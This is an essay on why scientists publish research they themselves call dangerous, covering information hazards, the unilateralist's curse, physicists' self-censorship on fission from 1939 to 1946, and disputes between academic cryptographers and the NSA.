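# Why researchers publish work they themselves call dangerous

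## What counts as publishing dangerous work, and why scientists publish at all

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a method for building viruses from synthetic DNA may speed up vaccine work but also help someone make a weapon. Much of the debate concerns authors who did not see the danger or who deny it. A narrower puzzle is why some authors publish a result and warn of its danger in the same document.

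In March 2022, researchers at a US drug company reported in a journal article that software they had built to predict toxicity could also design poisons. Sam Weiss Evans, in Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*, quotes their admission that they had been "naive" about misuse and had no training to consider it, though they were aware of the risk by the time they published.

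Self-flagged work is research whose authors say publicly, in the paper or around its release, that it could be dangerous. The term excludes work that only outsiders call dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a study of how a common medicine works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it. The researchers may never think of this, and if a critic raises it later, the study is still not self-flagged. This definition is practical because a public warning is on record, while danger is hard to delimit. Lewis and colleagues find no bright boundary between hazardous and harmless biology, and Sam Weiss Evans argues that all research is dual-use. A public warning also rules out the simplest explanation for publishing, which is that nobody noticed the risk.

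Authors have options between full publication and silence. They can redact a paper, publishing the result but leaving out the details others would need to repeat it. They can use managed access, which limits sensitive data, code or models to vetted users. AI developers use staged release, in which they release increasingly capable versions of a model or gradually give more groups of users access. Any of these may follow a prepublication review, in which someone checks the manuscript for security risks.

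### What scientists gain by publishing

Scientists have long felt pressure to publish, and some of it is moral. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms to which scientists hold one another. He called one of them "communism", in the sense of common ownership: a discovery belongs to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition for having made it. Scientists therefore fight over priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first. A scientist who withholds a finding gets no recognition for it and may lose respect. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself and whom the novelist Aldous Huxley thought "selfish and anti-social". Merton added that scientists condemn suppression even when it serves no ulterior motive. He inferred these norms from what scientists wrote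 and what made them indignant, so his essay is better evidence of what they admire than of how they behave.

The norm has no exception for harm. The legal scholar Gregg Bloche (2003), in *Rogue Science*, observes that scientific norms govern how researchers conduct an inquiry (report data accurately, describe methods so that others can repeat them) but not what anyone does with the answer. Science has no equivalent of medicine's Hippocratic tradition, which limits the purposes for which doctors may use their skills. When delegates drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, they also attached no political or social conditions to scientific freedom. The Soviet delegate wanted to commit science to "progress and democracy", but Eleanor Roosevelt warned that such aims could become a "pretext for the enslavement of science".

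Career incentives also encourage publication. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. After weighting by each country's number of researchers, they found that 97% of policies consider research outputs, 79% consider funding, and 61% count publications. A university scientist who withholds a paper therefore gives up a publication that a promotion committee would have counted. Lewis and colleagues likewise note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. Lim and colleagues did not study companies, where a release may instead promote a product, raise the share price or build a reputation.

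A warning can increase the reward for publishing. Calling a result dangerous implies that it works and matters, which may be enough to make a journalist or an official notice the paper. Lewis and colleagues worry that a public row over whether authors should have released something creates perverse incentives for people who seek notoriety or citations. The warning alone doesn't show that an author wanted attention, because a sincere author could write the same paragraph as a publicity-seeker. Sacrifices, such as holding back details that would have strengthened the paper or waiting while a competitor caught up, are better evidence of an author's motives.

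### The reasons authors give

Authors of self-flagged work seldom mention credit. They offer reasons of public benefit, and five of these recur. Each holds only under certain conditions.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that defenders need the information. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would try the same with the human disease. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper had helped security because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. The argument holds only if defenders can act on the information, they gain more from it than attackers do, and a private warning would not have been enough. A software company can sometimes ship a fix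 within days, but a new drug takes years, and attackers can use the paper during that time.

Another common claim is that others will find the result anyway. This argument depends on independent rediscovery, meaning that a second party reaches the same result without access to the first party's work, and on its happening soon. Lewis and colleagues distinguish two situations according to who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably know the result already or soon will, and publication mainly helps everyone else. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own, and publication gives it to them. A rival laboratory's plan to publish is therefore weak evidence of what a terrorist group could work out unaided.

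Some authors argue for publication on the grounds that nobody should rely on a result that other scientists cannot test. A case from 2013 gives this argument some support. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had a treatment, which limited the number of groups who could work on one. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories did receive the strains, their tests contradicted the original findings and an existing antitoxin turned out to work, so the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. But those laboratories used samples passed to them directly, before the sequence was public. The need for checking therefore supports full publication only where this kind of managed access would fail.

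The fourth reason is the political view that secrecy leaves the public uninformed about matters on which it should have a say. In the late 1970s staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments then knew, and printed it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon, but thought it worse for a small security elite to set nuclear policy without scrutiny. Their argument works only if citizens need the dangerous details themselves, and it is hard to see which vote or policy depended on knowing how the bomb worked. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives a stronger example from his own work on gene drives, a technique for spreading engineered genes through wild populations. He and his colleagues published early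 because they believed people deserve a voice in changes to ecosystems they share. They first consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the technique would be difficult to misuse because it spreads slowly, sequencing detects it easily, and a second gene drive can overwrite the first.

Finally, authors say that the details they release add little to what people already know. They tend to judge this by what their colleagues know, when they should judge it by what a likely misuser knows. Esvelt writes that when a team assembled horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from commercial DNA fragments, the possibility was "hardly a secret" to anyone familiar with the field. But most people would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses, and the press coverage made it for them. Authors who also claim that defenders need the details have to explain why those details would be important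 news to defenders but not to attackers.

### Information hazards

Most of these discussions now use vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom sets aside false information, though it can also hurt people.

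He then sorts the hazards by what one person passes to another. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility already in the open literature. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search.

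Removing a sequence or a method from a paper reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea in place. When researchers call their own work dangerous, the warning also draws attention to the danger. Lewis and colleagues cite a precedent in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Silence also has drawbacks, as does a late attempt to impose it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers a clumsy effort to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

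### The unilateralist's curse

Often several groups hold the same result, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too many releases, even if every group wants only the common good, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

Suppose ten groups hold a result that nobody should release. Each group weighs the matter carefully and separately, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With five groups it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%. In general, if N groups each err with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

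Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model. The release has some true value, negative if it does net harm, and each group sees that value plus a random error. A group goes wrong when its error is large enough to make a harmful release look beneficial. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true harm equals one standard deviation of error, each group has about a 16% chance of going wrong, and with four groups the chance of release reaches one half. They suggest that a careful group ask what it would believe if every other group had looked at the same question and decided against release. In one version of their model, a group on its own should act on any positive estimate, but if four groups can act, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

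The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that trained in the same field and read the same papers may accept the same faulty arguments. In the extreme case, all ten are right or wrong together, and the chance of release falls back to 10%. Real groups lie somewhere between. Shared error makes a bad release less likely, but it also makes a majority vote less effective at preventing one. With independent errors, a vote would almost always prevent the release, since the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong at once is about 1 in 7,000. With fully shared error, a vote would leave the risk at 10%, because the groups would all vote the same way.

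A cautious group that works out the 65% chance of publication may decide that its own restraint is pointless because others will publish anyway. If all ten groups reason like this, the result is certain to be published.

Writers disagree about how much this matters outside the model. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an internet forum post, argues that lone dissenters have done far more good than harm, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse, and that modern science, which rewards originality and being first, may have lost that counterweight. Armstrong (2016) takes a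 middle position in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He argues that existing institutions usually catch individual misjudgements. An over-optimistic drug chemist, for example, does little damage because years of safety testing follow. He considers the curse a serious problem where no such filter exists, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Work that researchers themselves call dangerous often falls into at least one of these categories.

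### Who is competent to judge

If authors are prone to optimism, someone else could decide whether to publish. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) sets out the case against leaving the decision to scientists. Judging a security risk requires knowing who might want to misuse a result and what they can already do. Scientists rarely have that expertise, and some of the evidence is classified. They also have a stake in the decision because they need publications. Evans and colleagues cite the 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. The NSABB, a US government advisory board on biosecurity, voted unanimously for publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, then said he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

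Officials have the opposite weakness. They may undervalue research because its benefits are usually remote and hard to foresee, especially for people outside the field. Evans and colleagues add that the public will blame an agency if a result it allowed to be published leads to a disaster, but nobody will thank it if the result leads to a cure ten years later. Regulators therefore have reason to overstate harm and understate benefit. Scientists who cannot predict what a regulator will object to may also drop harmless projects to be safe. Bloche thought government restrictions would generally do far more harm than good, and asked scientists to restrain themselves when a known enemy is both willing and able to use a result.

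Evans and colleagues would still let governments censor in exceptional cases, provided the restriction serves a compelling interest, is narrowly drawn, and is the least intrusive means available. They borrow these conditions from American free-speech law, and they also want the reviewers to be independent of the agencies that fund the research. Esvelt would have experts from several fields, with no stake in the outcome, confidentially review the riskiest experiments before anyone performs them. Such a panel would supply the knowledge that scientists and officials each lack, and it would judge the work before the researchers had a finished paper to lose.

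## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946: physicists agree to stop publishing

In 1939, an attempt to get physicists in several countries to withhold their results on nuclear fission failed. In 1940, American physicists set up an expert panel to decide which fission papers were safe to print. Unlike the panel Esvelt proposes, its members worked in the field they were judging, and they reviewed finished papers rather than planned experiments. The physicists mostly gave their warnings in private, so their papers are not strictly self-flagged work, but their surviving letters show how they weighed the danger against credit and principle. Scientists still compare new work to fission research, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did with a 2026 quantum result.

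### Szilard's appeal

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy when a neutron strikes it. They did not yet know whether the split also released neutrons. If it released more than one, those neutrons might split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart (1976) describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also thought secrecy was foreign to science, and because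 he was patenting his ideas, they suspected he wanted money. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that people at the time saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as "kind of a crank".

In New York in 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He expected fission to release too few neutrons for a chain reaction and thought caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen.

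On 2 February Szilard made a first, tentative appeal for secrecy in a letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led fission research in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he called the letter a precaution, said that the Americans had decided nothing, and promised to cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not ask for secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

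The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to withhold the work. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note reached New York, he argued that the secret was already out. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was feasible. He also thought American silence would put pressure on Joliot-Curie, because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own. Fermi was unconvinced, and they put the question to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist.

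While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish their priority, but the journals would delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to take part. A Washington group that had also detected neutrons promised to hold back future papers.

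### Why the Paris group published

Joliot-Curie cabled in early April that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, and then cabled that he had decided to publish. In a letter of 19 April, he wrote that his only reasons were that physicists whom Szilard had not contacted were also studying the question, and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy a chain reaction might release. He favoured an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory capable of doing the work.

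Joliot-Curie and his collaborators later recalled other reasons, which Weart collected. If they waited and others did not, they would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have been more persuasive. Joliot-Curie also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also thought a bomb was many years away, because physicists then believed it would take tons of natural uranium. Memories can shift over the years, but these are less flattering than the explanation in his letter, and Joliot-Curie had little reason to tell a competitor that he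 feared losing priority.

The French had poor information about their rivals. An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery. That group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The French, like Fermi, also believed that laboratories everywhere were searching for fission neutrons. According to Weart, the only other group then running a similar experiment was the one at Columbia, whose papers were already on hold.

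The refusal ended the plan. Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and even Szilard published his results. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Other laboratories would presumably have measured the number soon, so silence would only have delayed the programmes, and nobody can say for how long.

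### What changed in 1940

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editor not to print them yet. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that delaying publication hurt young physicists more than established ones, and he suggested to a government committee that the younger ones receive extra salary in compensation. The committee took no action on secrecy. In April an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

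Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon turned out to be suitable. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor could convert the common form of uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had not realised how much his paper revealed, and he agreed to delay it.

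Personal appeals could not reach authors who saw no connection between their work and weapons. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium is the intermediate step between uranium and plutonium, but McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not linked their result to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

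The protests helped a censorship plan already under way. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist. The official wartime history by Smyth (1945), *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal for a censorship committee to an April 1940 meeting at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. By early June, as the German army overran France, Breit was writing to journal editors. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, replied that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

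### How the review worked

An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the parent committee, which covered every field of possible military interest. Breit usually mailed it to the other five members of his uranium subcommittee, who included Pegram and Wigner. Breit then told the editor whether to publish. The subcommittee released papers it judged harmless and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

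No law required any of this. Historians slightly overstate the case when they describe the scheme as free of government involvement, because one member, Lyman Briggs, directed a federal agency and chaired the government's uranium committee. Breit told Weart (1975), in the interview *Gregory Breit*, that he had named his group after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

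Breit promised the editors that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The discoverers of plutonium benefited from this arrangement. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) carried a note that the journal had received the letter on 28 January 1941 and that they had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of recognition. But their discovery was exceptionally famous, so it is poor evidence of how a graduate student with a withheld thesis would have fared.

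In 1939 Weisskopf had offered the French much the same protection, a recorded date, but it gave them no assurance that others would wait, and an unpublished manuscript would have done little to attract funding. In 1940 Breit needed only one country's journals to cooperate, and their editors could delay a paper without first persuading every competing laboratory. The war had also made physicists such as Lawrence willing to accept restrictions.

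*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes letters that give a count of the withheld work. On 5 March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 letters and articles for publication. The committee's total may have been higher, because this count covers only one journal. Tate gave Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop the release. Condon thought that further delay would do "actual harm" to research, but he was nervous about the public's fear of spies and suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had overseen declassification for the wartime bomb project.

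Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would take advice. The surviving letters do not show whether Tate took any. Tate had already told Tolman that the authors favoured publication and that the shorter papers contained only what the government had already indicated in Smyth's history, which it released days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue.

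### How much the secrecy achieved

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that withholding results mattered. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Both Weart and Quist (in *Security Classification of Information*) think the American figure could have changed the German programme's course. But it would have removed only one of several obstacles, so Germany might still not have built a bomb. The credit also belongs to Szilard and Pegram, who, before Breit's committee was operating, had persuaded Fermi not to publish.

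The committee worked under unusually favourable conditions. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, and most physicists regarded Nazi Germany as a common danger. Government money soon gave physicists other work. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, and Smyth reports that war work eventually left the committee with almost no papers. Military research could also replace some of the rewards of publishing. Breit, who moved to other weapons work during the war, told Weart that many scientists wanted the bomb project because it let them pursue their scientific interests and advance their postwar careers.

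Despite secrecy in the United States, the British physicist John Cockcroft suggested in December 1940 that plutonium was worth investigating. He may not have reached the idea independently, since the neptunium paper was in print and Britain and the United States had begun to exchange information.

The silence was easy to notice. TIME told its wartime readers that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared monthly instead of twice a month. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague had reported in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Ptak quotes, at second hand, a Soviet physicist's recollection that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*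 recounts that Flerov, an army lieutenant by 1942, looked through recent foreign journals, found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, and inferred that Western scientists were working on a weapon.

Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, a senior Soviet nuclear physicist. When he got no answer, according to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Stalin. On 28 September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Flerov's letter was probably only one cause, since the Wilson Center attributes the programme both to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence about the Anglo-American project.

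Flerov's inference illustrates Bostrom's warning that concealing an idea can signal its value. Breit's committee could withhold technical details, but it could not hide the drop in publications from an active field. Printing every harmless paper would not have solved the problem, because many of the people who would have written those papers had moved to secret work.

Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's 1939 campaign failed in its immediate aim but led to the first serious system of security review among physicists. The scientists who began that system had expected it to be temporary, but civilian officials and then the army absorbed it into their own secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946, four months after the plutonium papers appeared. Quist explains that the Act restricted nearly all information about atomic energy from the moment anyone produced it, even outside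 government.

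## Academic cryptography and the US National Security Agency, 1977 to the 1990s

No equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covered research on codes. When university researchers began to publish on encryption in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to restrain them with export rules, patent law and persuasion. The warnings of danger came mainly from the government. The researchers thought it more dangerous to leave computer networks unprotected, so little of what they published counts as work they themselves called dangerous.

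Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In November of that year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Rivest (2026) explains in *On the growth of cryptography* that each person has a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key will decrypt it, and nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. Diffie and Hellman did not yet know how to build the full system. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a method, now known as RSA, whose security rests partly on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers.

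In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) lists the NSA's worries about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt encryption that the NSA could not easily break, or learn from the literature that their existing codes were weak. Publications might also help someone break American codes, which stay in service for decades. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on systems meant to last until 2030. Wallerstein adds that too much secrecy could also harm security, because businesses without good encryption would be exposed to fraud and to sabotage by foreign agents.

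Hellman had made a similar argument in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, which Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in a history of the dispute. Hellman accepted that secret cryptography had served the Allies well in the war, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for it. He had also tried to avoid the NSA's sensitive topics, but its staff would not tell him what they were. Decades later he was more critical of his motives. He recalled thinking "Forget about what's right", because he would never have more influence on society. He recognised the danger in this after watching a documentary about the atomic bomb scientists, who had kept working after Germany's defeat and then found reasons for doing so. He still believed that most of his decisions were correct. The MIT group had a financial interest as well, since the university applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977.

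### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

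Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish. On a broad reading of the law, a talk about encryption algorithms might count as exporting arms, but a prosecution might not survive a free-speech challenge. Hellman recalled the lawyer saying that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also recommended that Hellman present his graduate students' papers for them, because the university might struggle to justify paying the students' legal bills and a long court case would be harder on a new PhD than on a tenured professor. Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage on 10 October while Hellman presented their work.

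Its effect at MIT is harder to separate from that of other causes. In August *Scientific American* had described RSA and offered readers a free copy of the technical report. Corrigan-Gibbs puts the number of requests at 7,000, and according to *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023) many people waited more than four months for a copy. Legal worries and the volume of mail could both have caused the delay. The full paper appeared in a journal in February 1978. MIT also adopted a lasting practice of sending its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment, which let the agency object to a paper but gave it no advance access.

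### Davida's patent and the MIT grants

A 1951 law allows a defence agency to have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, through an affiliated foundation, applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. If he revealed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal.

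Landau (1988), in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, reports that the NSA had requested the order. The university's chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research, and newspapers took up the story. In June 1978, about two months after imposing the order, the government withdrew it and called it a "bureaucratic snafu". It did not lift a similar order on three Seattle engineers, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler, until October.

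The NSA also tried to intervene before researchers had any results. In the summer of 1980 its director told the NSF that work proposed by Adleman and Rivest would probably damage national security if they published it, and suggested that the NSA fund it instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified. The NSF funded him that December, but on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected and negotiated different wording before Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

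Early review had already failed once, when the NSA examined and approved the earlier proposal that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to an internal history, the proposal's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Esvelt wants experts to review risky biology before anyone performs the experiments, but reviewers may be able to learn much less from a mathematician's proposal.

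### Inman's appeal and the study group

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter. He was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since he thought its only buyers were governments and drug dealers. He visited Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere, and researchers told him that commercial computers would need protection that the government was not going to supply. Inman still feared that foreign governments would use the researchers' methods. He first had staff draft a bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it made no progress because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade. In January 1979 he broke with the agency's tradition of silence and argued in a public speech that uncontrolled publication threatened national security. He asked academics for a dialogue and warned that the agency might seek legislation if the two sides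 could not agree.

The American Council on Education, a universities' association, responded in 1980 by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays, explaining them as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

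Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that electronic espionage against poorly protected businesses was a greater risk to the country than open research.

The available counts suggest that the NSA seldom intervened. Wallerstein reports that it had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found security implications in two, which it resolved with the authors. Landau gives 35 papers by the same year and says the agency asked for changes and deletions in two. On either count, it objected to roughly one paper in twenty. The field then produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so the scheme reached a sizeable share of them. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency said only that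 it had requested changes in "a small number", but Landau knew of at least one researcher who had left work unpublished at its request. These figures cannot include papers that authors abandoned or never submitted.

### The Fiat–Shamir secrecy order

The next dispute began with an invention by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had devised a practical way to prove identity with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. A smart card could use it to prove it was genuine without giving a dishonest shopkeeper anything to copy. They applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986 and spent that summer lecturing on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States.

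On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. The authors had to warn every American who had seen the work about the penalties for passing it on, and to name the foreigners who had seen it. Shamir told the organisers of a May conference in New York that they were supposed to destroy their copies of the paper.

The inventors had helped bring about the order by writing that their method had "potential military applications", which obliged the Patent Office to show the application to all the defence agencies. The Army's evaluators did not know that the inventors were foreign or had already publicised the work. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, which had not known about the order, and the government withdrew it within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir thanked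 its staff when he gave his talk as planned on 26 May. Landau thinks the agency had reason to help, because researchers who trusted it would keep sending it their papers.

### Bernstein's challenge to the export rules

Export controls delayed publication for much longer. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle at Berkeley in 1990 and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, reports that the department told him two years later that he did. It classed Snuffle as a munition and at first required a licence for his academic paper and plain-English instructions as well as the code. Officials did not concede that he could publish the paper freely until June 1995, after he had sued.

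A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 after the government moved the controls to the Commerce Department. A divided appeals court agreed on 6 May 1999. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely once they referred a case to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The rules also let an author export printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a disk.

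In September the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Seven years after the department's first answer, Bernstein still had no settled right to put his program online.

### Discoveries that stayed secret

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was one of two organisations that made important discoveries in cryptography in the same period and kept them secret. In 1970 its mathematician James Ellis proposed what he called non-secret encryption, the idea behind public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way to agree on a key much like the one Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ made the work public in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret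 Encryption*).

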